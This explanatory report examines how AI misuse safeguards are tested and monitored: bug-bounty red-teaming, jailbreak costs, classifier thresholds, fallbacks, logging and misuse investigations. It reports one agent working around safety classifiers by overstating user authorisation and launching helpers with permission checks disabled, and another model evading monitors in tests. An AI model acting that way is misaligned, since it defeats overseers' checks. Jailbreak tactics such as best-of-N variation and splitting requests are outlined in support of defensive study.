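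The minimum time to find a vulnerability depends partly on how many are found. The fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the two systems are equally hard to break. This weakens a comparison the paper highlights, in which the final system's single vulnerability took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum time of the four systems. The paper acknowledges that such measures depend heavily on how much red-teaming each system receives.

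#### Differences between the campaigns

The systems also guarded different assistants. The separate guards protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade protected Opus 4, and the final system protected Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the difference matters much, because earlier work found that most of the protection comes from the guards. They argue this only for the comparison between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, but it should apply to Sonnet 4.5 too.

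The change in questions may matter more, because the researchers replaced four of the eight before testing the cascade. In the 2025 study, more than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question but only four included an answer to the hardest, so replacing half the set could easily change how many attacks get answers to six questions.

The researchers also raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants practice questions with their rubrics, which should have led to more discoveries. But they cut the rewards for attacks that got fewer questions answered. An attack that gets answers to six of the eight questions is a high-risk vulnerability, and the lower rewards may have discouraged participants from reporting them.

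Participants could gain experience from one campaign to the next, which would make the later systems look weaker than they are. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes how the company moved participants from a programme that ended in May 2025 to a new one on Opus 4. The confounds therefore don't all favour the final system, and their combined effect could go either way.

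#### Experts outside the bounty programme

Red-teaming results depend on the attackers' skill and tools, and a large number of attempts does not make up for a lack of either. The clearest evidence is in a footnote in the paper. No bounty participant found a jailbreak that made the two-stage cascade answer all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty had produced 569,000 attempts by then.

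The paper reports no comparable success against the final system. Anthropic's summary for general readers describes that system as having "no universal jailbreak yet discovered". Given what happened with the cascade, this is best read as meaning only that no one who had tried so far had found one.

### Effort and real misuse

Participants found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system in a total of 1,736 hours. The 95% interval runs from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours. The participant who succeeded needed only 30 hours. The total is more relevant to how often a group like this one would succeed, while the 30 hours show how quickly one able person can succeed.

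*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks and tried them on four assistants under the same conditions. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those two above $14,200.

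FAR.AI tested assistants under identical conditions, which removes most of the confounds in Anthropic's comparison. But it used what it calls a basic set of attacks, so its results show whether an assistant withstands known techniques and are less informative about attackers who study one guard for weeks. FAR.AI also notes that an attacker whose request fails on one assistant can take it to another. Making one system harder to break may therefore move some misuse to other systems without preventing it.

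None of these numbers measures how often misuse succeeds. Using the final system's 5.1 vulnerabilities per million attempts as the success rate would give a figure that is far too low, because the campaign counts a working method once, while real attackers can reuse and share it. With 100 cases of misuse per million exchanges, that rate would predict only about one success in two billion exchanges. A single harmful answer can also do damage, but an attack has to produce six to count as high-risk. On the other hand, most users with bad intentions are probably less skilled and persistent than people competing for $35,000. The decision rule for blocking depends on the miss rate on real traffic, which red-teaming can't measure.

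Results from red-teaming on one subject may not carry over to others. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays only for jailbreaks that get the model to answer its questions about biological threats. A guard that does well there could still miss requests for malicious software. Participants must also sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers the questions and any jailbreaks they find, even after Anthropic has fixed them. This keeps effective attacks out of circulation but also prevents outsiders from checking how serious the reported vulnerabilities were.

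According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The government nevertheless ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic complied by disabling the model for everyone. Anthropic believed that a report of a narrow jailbreak had prompted the order. It disputed how serious that jailbreak was, because the demonstration it saw had revealed only minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic has since restored access, though it expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

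Independent testers have had similar disagreements with developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave writes that AI companies listen to the findings of FAR.AI, which he leads, but dispute their severity. A shared severity scale might help. Anthropic has drafted one that adds up four scores: how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating, however many questions it gets the model to answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a similar scale for the whole industry. The forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New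 framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

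## Observation of deployed systems: blocking, fallbacks and complaints

Live traffic can show how often a guard interferes with ordinary users, which red-teaming can't. The least disruptive way to measure this is shadow deployment, in which the guard classifies each exchange but every user still gets the normal answer. Before turning on blocking, developers learn how many exchanges the guard would have stopped. Because answers aren't cut off, staff can also read a flagged one in full and judge whether it was misuse.

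Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so the second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received.

This flag rate also includes any misuse the guard caught. If 100 of the 500 flags were correct, the false positive rate would be 0.04%, but the paper doesn't report how many were.

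Shadow deployment also can't show how people react to a block. A student who rewords an innocent question three times may produce three more flags, while another may give up and leave. The flag rate could therefore rise or fall once the guard starts blocking.

### Why the older guards have two refusal rates

The 0.05% looks like a large improvement on the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues measured in 2025. Anthropic's summary for general readers calls it an 87% drop. But the 2026 paper also gives a much lower figure for separate input and output guards:

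| System | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|
| Separate guards, 2025 study | 0.38% |
| Separate guards, later version | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% |
| Final system | 0.050% |

The first two rows describe different versions of the same design. Their thresholds are the most likely reason for the gap in refusal rates, which Cunningham and colleagues don't explain. Sharma and colleagues let their guards add up to 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on longer WildChat conversations. The later version had a limit of 0.1% on WildChat, a fifth as much, and its refusal rate on live traffic is also about a fifth of the earlier version's.

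The difference may also come partly from the unit of counting. The 2025 figure is 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, while the 2026 paper counts queries, and one conversation can contain many queries. Chance does not plausibly explain the difference, because a rate of 0.073% would produce only about four refusals in 5,000.

The final system refused about a third fewer exchanges than the later version of the separate guards, not 87% fewer. It refused more than the two systems that came between them, including about 140 more exchanges per million than the two-stage cascade. Its clear advantage over the cascade is that it uses much less compute.

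### Claude Fable 5 at launch

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity safeguards, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with new classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). If one of these classifiers flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

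Previous biology classifiers blocked a narrow set of requests about biological weapons, but Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic was no longer confident in the narrow version, partly because well-funded groups might want help with dangerous research and partly because the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

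The cybersecurity classifier also covered a wide range of offensive tasks. Anthropic ran its hacking tests on a version of Fable 5 that blocked flagged requests instead of falling back, and the model made no progress on them. Nobody tried to evade the classifier in those tests, so they don't measure how well it would resist attack.

Complaints began almost immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch made the system switch to Opus 4.8, but that the question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. In its June statement on the government's suspension order, Anthropic acknowledged that many users had called the safeguards too broad.

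These mistakes affected some users much more than others. Opus 4.8 can explain protein well, so the switch did little harm there. But a molecular biologist who wanted the new model for its scientific ability lost the main reason to use it. The 5% figure averages over both kinds of user, and many more who never ask about biology or security.

### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 had a fourth new safeguard, for requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing specialised chips or training infrastructure. The Fable 5 *System Card* (2026) explains that Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models.

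The original version of this safeguard let Fable 5 answer but deliberately made the answer less useful, without telling the user. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic could change the prompt, add a "steering vector" to the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, or use a version of the model with a small amount of extra training. The company expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

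The rate could be much higher than that average for a few organisations. If 0.1% of organisations produced 0.1% of the traffic and received all the interventions, about 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer. If they produced 1% of the traffic, the share would be 3%.

AI researchers objected strongly. Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", and critics argued that academics could no longer confidently benchmark the model or use it for public-interest research, according to Understanding AI. A benchmark score might measure the hidden safeguard instead of the model. Users also couldn't report false alarms they didn't know about, so Anthropic would have lost one of its main ways of finding them.

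Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Requests flagged by this safeguard now fall back to an Opus model with a notice. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reproduces Anthropic's explanation, which describes a real trade-off. An invisible safeguard can be narrower because attackers get no signal that it has caught them. Attackers can more easily find ways around a visible one, so it has to cover more requests and will produce more false positives. Anthropic said it had chosen the hidden version to ship quickly with very few false positives.

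A false alarm can do more damage when it is hidden, because a user who doesn't know that an answer was deliberately weakened may build on it for weeks. A visible fallback notice lets the user check the answer or use another model. Counting false alarms therefore isn't enough to decide which version of a system is better for users.

### Why Anthropic chose a wide margin

Anthropic knew that its visible safeguards would block many harmless requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The company judged that one misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic.

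Biology requests are also hard to classify by purpose. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. People planning a weapon can describe their work as this kind of research.

Another reason for the broad block was speed, since a classifier that recognises biology is easier to build than one that separates dangerous biology from the rest. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise guard would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. During that time, people with no interest in biology would also have had to use an older model. This is a good argument for a temporary broad block, but Anthropic also had a commercial interest in an early release.

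A topic classifier can select exchanges for a second classifier to check instead of blocking them itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system that works this way, with a second classifier that takes more compute to run. The second classifier must reliably tell harmful biology from legitimate research, which Anthropic was still working on when it released Fable 5.

The margin also protects against jailbreaks, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Suppose a harmful request has a raw score of 3 and a jailbreak lowers it by 4, to −1. A guard with a threshold of 0 misses the request, but one with a threshold of −2 still catches it. With the lower threshold, the guard also blocks every harmless request that scores between −2 and 0. Many jailbreaks then unlock only tasks inside this margin, which are probably harmless. A margin gives little protection against a jailbreak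 that hides the request completely, because the request's score could fall below any usable threshold.

According to Anthropic, the report that led to the June suspension described a jailbreak inside the margin. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

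Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic was right about the other models, this classifier prevented very little additional harm, because an attacker could use one of those instead. But it may have helped restore access to the model, since Anthropic developed it with the government during the suspension.

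### What changed by September

Anthropic first reduced false alarms in biology. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the guard. In its own tests, the 7 August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now trigger far fewer fallbacks.

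If the new classifier catches everything it should, about 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic now considers safe to answer. Most of the other 15% may be legitimate too, because Fable 5 still falls back for dual-use subjects such as virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Requests that trigger a fallback in these subjects now go to Opus 5, a newer model than the original fallback.

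Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports similar progress in cybersecurity. The new guard blocks defensive work, including secure coding and incident response, less often than Fable 5's guard did at launch, but more often than Opus 5's does. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin than on Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

One change allowed users to search source code for vulnerabilities. The guard still blocks the same task on compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies distribute most commercial software. Defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled version, so the form of the file is a clue to the user's purpose. The clue is imperfect because attackers can read open-source code, and defenders sometimes need to inspect another company's compiled program.

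Anthropic tested the guard partly on real traffic, which is better evidence than invented prompts. But a language model classified which sessions were purely defensive, so the measured false alarms depend on its classifications. The vulnerability requests came from traffic that Anthropic's monitoring probes had flagged. Requests that those probes miss would be absent from the test, and the deployed guard might miss them too, because it also begins with a probe.

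The guard caught every example in a separate test of harmful cybersecurity requests. This shows that Anthropic has reduced false alarms without an obvious loss of coverage, but it does not show that the guard catches all misuse in live traffic.

### Comparing 5% with 0.05%

Fable 5's "fewer than 5% of sessions" looks a hundred times worse than the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Much of that difference could come from the unit, because a session with many exchanges has many chances of a flag. If each exchange has a probability *q* of being flagged, independently of the others, then

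share of sessions with at least one flag = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>,

where *n* is the number of exchanges in a session. With *q* = 0.05% and *n* = 100, this gives 4.9%. A coding session in which the model works through a long task could easily have that many exchanges. With ten exchanges per session, *q* would have to be about 0.5% to give the same result, ten times the rate on Sonnet 4.5.

Flags aren't independent, since someone who asks one biology question will probably ask another. The same number of flags therefore affects fewer sessions, so the rate per exchange could be higher than the formula gives. Nobody can convert one published figure into the other without the number of exchanges per session.

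Even so, Fable 5's guards were probably much stricter. The Sonnet 4.5 system covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Fable 5's covered most of biology and chemistry as well as hacking and distillation. Anthropic also deliberately chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5. The 0.05% figure shows that a guard for a narrow subject can run with few interruptions, but it doesn't predict how often a guard would interrupt people in a subject where many of them do legitimate work.

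The term "false positive" can exclude some blocks that disrupt legitimate work. The Fable 5.1 system card uses it for requests that the classifier is not intended to block. An authorised security tester who asks for an exploit is asking for something Anthropic does intend to block, so the block is correct by this definition, but anyone measuring disruption to legitimate work would count it as a false alarm.

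### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI relies more on the assistant itself to refuse. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, including over long tasks, and to be more cautious with users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. The company also restricts access to advanced cyber help.

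A refusal by the assistant can be less disruptive than a block, because the assistant can decline one part of a request and help with the rest. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than its predecessor both at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. But changing the assistant's behaviour usually requires more training, whereas a developer can change a classifier's threshold in minutes.

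OpenAI also runs monitors whenever external users have Astra use tools. These check for misaligned behaviour by the model, such as going beyond what the user authorised. They cover harm that no user asked for, which a guard that scores only the request would miss. OpenAI describes the computing power they require as significant.

Astra sometimes evaded the monitors in tests that instructed it to, and it controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did. OpenAI found no sign that Astra breaks safety restrictions more often in general. The overview gives no refusal rate on live traffic, so it doesn't show whether Astra's users have more or less legitimate work refused than Fable 5's users do.

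### Verified access

Better classifiers can't solve the authorised tester's problem, because the tester and a criminal may send exactly the same request. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It expects to block such requests on Fable 5 until it can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

Verification helps by changing the base rate of misuse. Suppose 5% of requests for a certain kind of exploit are misuse. If misuse is 100 times rarer among verified users, their rate is 0.05%. A guard that should block the request from a stranger could then allow it from a verified tester, even though it scores the text the same way.

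Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives researchers more permissive biology safeguards, and its Cyber Verification Program does the same for security work. In September, the cyber programme covered Opus 5, and Mythos 5.1 was due to follow. Permissions for one subject needn't extend to another. When Anthropic announced its biology access in June, it planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

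Anthropic also offers the model's abilities through a narrower product, Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs for a person to review. Any customer on the Claude Enterprise plan can use it. It gives defenders much of the benefit without an unrestricted model, but it doesn't help with work outside its scope.

OpenAI, too, reserves Astra's most advanced cyber help for approved users. It also gives less help to users flagged as suspicious. Requiring approval excludes everyone who hasn't applied, including many honest people, while flagging leaves a new attacker with ordinary access until something raises suspicion.

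In both kinds of programme, the company has to check users' identities and affiliations. Applicants have to disclose these and wait, which is easier for a hospital or a large security firm than for a student or an independent researcher. Verified accounts are also more attractive to thieves, and a verified employee can still misuse one.

In the June suspension, an order about foreign nationals cut off every user because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

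### Settings on cloud platforms

Many organisations build products on language models that they access through a cloud provider. For some kinds of flag, these providers let customers choose whether to block the content or only report it. By 2025, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service had an "annotate only" setting, which returned the filter's verdict with the answer, and an "annotate and block" setting. Google's Model Armor had "inspect only" and "inspect and block" settings, and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails offered a similar choice.

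The providers also let customers adjust how readily some filters acted, but the controls differed. Microsoft's filters rated the severity of content, while Google's settings for its Gemini models included thresholds based on the probability that content was harmful. A "medium" setting therefore meant different things on the two platforms.

Annotation lets the customer run its own shadow deployment. A company that makes software for police investigators, for example, knows far more about its users than the cloud provider does. It could run a violence filter for a month without blocking anything, see how many crime reports the filter flags and then choose a threshold.

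Annotation leaves the decision to block to the customer, who may be the person misusing the model. This matters a great deal if the filter is meant to stop that customer from building a weapon, but little if it protects shoppers on the customer's site from insults. Microsoft required approval before a customer could switch its main content filters to annotation only. Such controls make sense when the harm would fall on people outside the customer's product.

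### Blocking, fallback and annotation compared

The earlier decision rule compares the cost of a miss, *M*, with the cost of a false block, *F*. A fallback has some of each cost. Let *g* be the cost of an unnecessary fallback as a share of *F*, and let *u* be the share of the harm that switching to the older model prevents. If *p* is the probability of misuse and nobody can undo the harm later, then

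expected cost of a fallback = (1 − *p*)*gF* + *p*(1 − *u*)*M*.

Allowing the request costs *pM* and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Setting these equal to the cost of a fallback gives the range in which a fallback is best:

*gF* / (*uM*) < *p* / (1 − *p*) < (1 − *g*)*F* / ((1 − *u*)*M*).

There is such a range only if *u* is greater than *g*. In other words, the switch has to prevent a larger share of the harm than the share of value it takes from a legitimate user. If a miss is as bad as 100 false blocks and an unnecessary fallback costs a fifth as much as a block, the thresholds are:

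| Share of harm the switch prevents (*u*) | Fallback beats allowing above | Blocking beats fallback above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.22% | 7.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.40% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 or less | never the best choice | never the best choice |

(In the last row, the choice is between allowing and blocking, with a threshold of about 1%.)

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why fallback suits Fable 5. Fable 5 is much better at hacking than older models, so switching to Opus 4.8 removes much of the added danger while still giving most students a good answer. For a simple task that Opus 4.8 can also do, switching prevents much less harm unless Opus 4.8 refuses. Developers have to reconsider the choice whenever they upgrade the fallback model. Anthropic moved biology fallbacks to Opus 5 but kept cybersecurity fallbacks on Opus 4.8, probably because Opus 5 is considerably better at writing exploits.

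Annotation disrupts nobody's work, but it prevents harm only if a person or program acts on it. A visible block prevents the most harm immediately, but it also interrupts legitimate users the most. Attackers can learn from it which wording to change, and honest users can see that something went wrong and appeal. Anthropic accepts reports of mistaken flags through its products and keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives.

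AI agents can react to blocks too. Anthropic found through internal monitoring that Mythos 5.1 in rare cases worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In even rarer cases, the model started helper agents with permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. According to Anthropic, the model was trying to finish the user's task and not pursuing a goal of its own. A developer who blocks an agent therefore has to consider what it will try next, much as with a human user.

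A block can also reveal something about the material that triggered it. *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in October 2026, proposes that defenders treat guardrail responses as possible signs of a security problem. Suppose a model reviews a company's code without interruption until a guard stops it at one function. The function may be harmless, but the company has a reason to inspect it. An attacker with the same code could draw the same conclusion, so a block that withholds the details of a vulnerability might still help someone find it.

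## Observation of deployed systems: logging, later review and action on accounts

Once an exchange is over, staff can investigate only what the system stored. OpenAI tells developers that its abuse-monitoring logs can contain prompts, answers and classifier outputs, and that it normally keeps them for up to 30 days. A useful record needs at least the fields below, which are filled in with invented values for the student who asked about the Equifax breach.

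| Field | Example | What it allows later |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 May, 10:32 | Putting events in order and spotting bursts of attempts |
| Pseudonymous account | User 7f3a | Linking exchanges without showing reviewers a name |
| Scores | Probe 1.8, second guard −0.6 | Finding near misses and trying out other thresholds |
| Category | Cybersecurity | Choosing a reviewer and measuring errors by subject |
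| Classifier version | Cyber guard 12 | Separating changes in traffic from changes in the guard |
| Threshold | 0 | Explaining why the system acted or didn't |
| Action | Allowed | Showing which answers the guard stopped or replaced |
| Review outcome | Harmless | Calculating precision and labelling training examples |

The classifier version and threshold are easy to leave out of a log. When Anthropic updated its biology guard in August, fallbacks fell by about 85%. An analyst who had only a weekly count of flags could have mistaken that for a sudden drop in biological misuse.

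The log also needs scores for exchanges that the guard did not flag. Without them, nobody can calculate how many more exchanges a lower threshold would have stopped, or find the ones that only just passed.

### What a block hides

If a guard blocks the student's question, the log contains no answer, so a reviewer has to guess what the assistant would have written. This is the problem of selective labels, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Similarly, a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

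Staff can learn some of what would have happened without a block by running the blocked request again in a closed test system and reading the answer. That still doesn't show what the user would have asked next or done with the answer. Staff could also let a small random share of flagged exchanges through, which is reasonable for spam but not for chemical weapons.

Reviewing only flagged exchanges creates a second gap. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, the guard flagged 595, of which 95 were misuse. Reviewers who read all 595 can calculate precision (16%) but not recall, because the flagged exchanges don't show how much misuse the guard missed. Their labels would also provide retraining examples only of the kinds of misuse that the guard already catches.

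### Estimating the misses

To estimate misses, someone has to read exchanges that the guard passed. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 of the 999,405 unflagged exchanges, chosen at random, and find no misuse. If a share *q* of the unflagged exchanges is misuse, then

probability of finding none = (1 − *q*)<sup>10,000</sup>.

This probability is 5% when *q* is about 0.03%, so the reviewers can rule out much higher values with reasonable confidence. But 0.03% of 999,405 is about 300 misses, so recall could be as low as 95/(95 + 300), or 24%, although the guard's true recall in the example is 95%. To show that recall is at least 90%, the reviewers would have to read about a quarter of all the exchanges and find no misses.

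Reviewers can use the scores to decide where to look. In a cascade like the one Anthropic tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe would escalate about 55,000 of the million exchanges to the second guard, which would flag 595 and clear the other 54,405. If reviewers read 5,000 of the cleared exchanges and find one case of misuse, they can estimate that the second guard missed about 11 cases in the whole group (54,405/5,000). A single case is weak evidence, so the 95% interval is wide, from one miss to about 60.

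Reading exchanges from the escalated group is still a much better way to find examples of misses. If all five of the guard's misses are in that group, reading 5,000 of its exchanges gives a 38% chance of finding at least one. Reading 10,000 exchanges from all the unflagged traffic gives a 5% chance.

However, sampling only the escalated group leaves out the 945,000 exchanges that the probe passed with a low score. Confident errors like those that made Majhi and colleagues' cascade fail would all be among them. If the reviewers read another 5,000 exchanges from this low-scoring group and find no misses, the group could still contain about 570. For the same amount of reading, sampling by score therefore finds more misses but puts a weaker limit on how many remain.

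Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly label one harmless exchange in 5,000 as misuse, a random sample of 10,000 will produce about two false misses, which become about 200 when scaled up from a 1% sample to the full traffic. A second person should therefore check every miss the first reports.

Complaints from victims are another source of evidence, and they don't depend on the guard's verdicts. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* describes a lawsuit by a woman who complained to OpenAI in November 2025. She alleges that OpenAI's systems had already flagged her stalker's account over "mass casualty weapons", and that the company restored his access after a human review. The allegations show why staff who receive a complaint should look up earlier flags on the reported account.

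### Patterns across conversations and accounts

Some misuse would escape even a reviewer who read every exchange, because each exchange is harmless on its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a buyer in Russia used Claude to obtain goods with military uses through other countries. He asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, all ordinary office work.

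Another user, in Iran, built malicious software by dividing it into small web-development tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found that its safeguards worked less consistently when he spread the work over later, smaller sessions.

A system that links requests can add up weak evidence. If the requests are independent, then

log odds after *n* requests = log odds before + Σ log(*L*<sub>i</sub>),

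where *L*<sub>i</sub> is how many times more likely an attacker is than an ordinary user to send request *i*. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker and every request in a series is twice as likely to come from one. The first request raises the probability of misuse from 0.01% to 0.02%, which no guard would act on. After 14 requests, it is 62%.

Requests from one person, like repeated flags, are rarely independent, so 62% is too high. A high total is therefore a better reason to investigate an account than to close it automatically.

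Detecting other patterns requires comparing requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. A guard that judges each prompt separately may pass the successful one, but a log shows hundreds of near-copies from the same user.

Accounts also don't always correspond to individual people. The user in Iran had accounts in 16 organisations, while one account in Anthropic's report belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Investigators linked the reseller to a banned network of accounts because both used the same proxies, which are computers that relay internet traffic. Such links can be misleading, since honest customers may use the same proxy service.

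Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The results suggest that an attacker's technical sophistication and range of techniques may not be good measures of the risk they pose. But this study also has a selective-labels problem, because it includes only attackers whom Anthropic caught.

### Biology researchers whose intent was unclear

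The most difficult cases in the September report concern five biology projects. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could help it spread and evade the immune system. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, so a company that kept no logs would have had nothing further to review or act on.

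Anthropic investigated because the application listed a military research institute as the site of the work. Staff found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised where its traffic came from, used a service that stored no conversations and sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other AI companies and the authorities. The platform's operator regained access within days.

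In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The exchanges all took place on older or smaller models, because the guards on stronger ones block such work. Anthropic estimates that the models provided limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design.

The guards didn't block the grant application in the third case. It concerned the family of viruses that includes smallpox, but proposed to weaken a virus by deleting a gene. The guards also let the work in the last two cases, which involved venoms and toxins with possible medical uses, proceed with little interference. They were meant to keep known biological weapons away from novices, so letting through new research on drug-like molecules was not a malfunction.

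Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that the company doesn't know whether the virus research was meant for weapons (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). But Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the report before publication, described the users as "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". The published evidence shows research with both peaceful and military uses, done by people who concealed where they were, but it doesn't establish that Weber's description is correct.

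Because of this concealment, Anthropic could act without establishing what the users intended. It banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for breaking its rules on supported regions. A breach of those rules is easier to prove than a plan to make a weapon, but they would give no grounds for banning a researcher who did the same work openly in a permitted country.

Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of which seem to be harmless civilian science. It concludes that classifiers can't reliably identify intent in such work, and that providers also need to keep data and verify users.

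### What a ban can prevent

The September report also describes six cases involving conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, hiding its goals and splitting the work across sessions. The guards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

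Anthropic then banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude. Similarly, in Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on local models, so closing his account stopped further development with Claude but did not disable it.

In these cases, the decision rule's *d*, the share of harm that later action can prevent, falls as the project continues. It may be high in the first week and close to zero once the software is finished, so investigating quickly can matter as much as investigating accurately.

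Investigations can also improve the guards. Anthropic has introduced new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, and says it built lessons from these cases into its safeguards. Such classifiers will probably work best on projects similar to those its staff have already found.

Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in the report involved Fable or Mythos models. We would expect this if their stricter guards worked. But Fable 5 came out in June, near the end of the period the report covers, and the report includes only misuse that Anthropic detected.

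### The 30-day rule

A provider can link exchanges only if it stores them. Before Fable 5, many business customers used Claude with zero data retention, meaning the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for Mythos-class models, including when customers reach them through another company's cloud. Most users of Claude's consumer apps noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

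Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N attacks, espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that may become visible only across many requests.

GitHub (2026) announced that Fable 5 was the only Claude model in its Copilot coding assistant with this requirement. It left the model off by default, so an organisation's administrator had to accept the storage before anyone in it could use the model.

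Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* summarises the objections that banks, law firms, healthcare companies and other regulated businesses had to the rule. A firm that lets another company hold sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. Some rules also restrict who may read legally privileged documents or reports on drug safety, so an Anthropic reviewer might not be allowed to see them.

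In September, Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it designed with more than 100 customers. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches recent traffic for serious misuse and flags it to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything.

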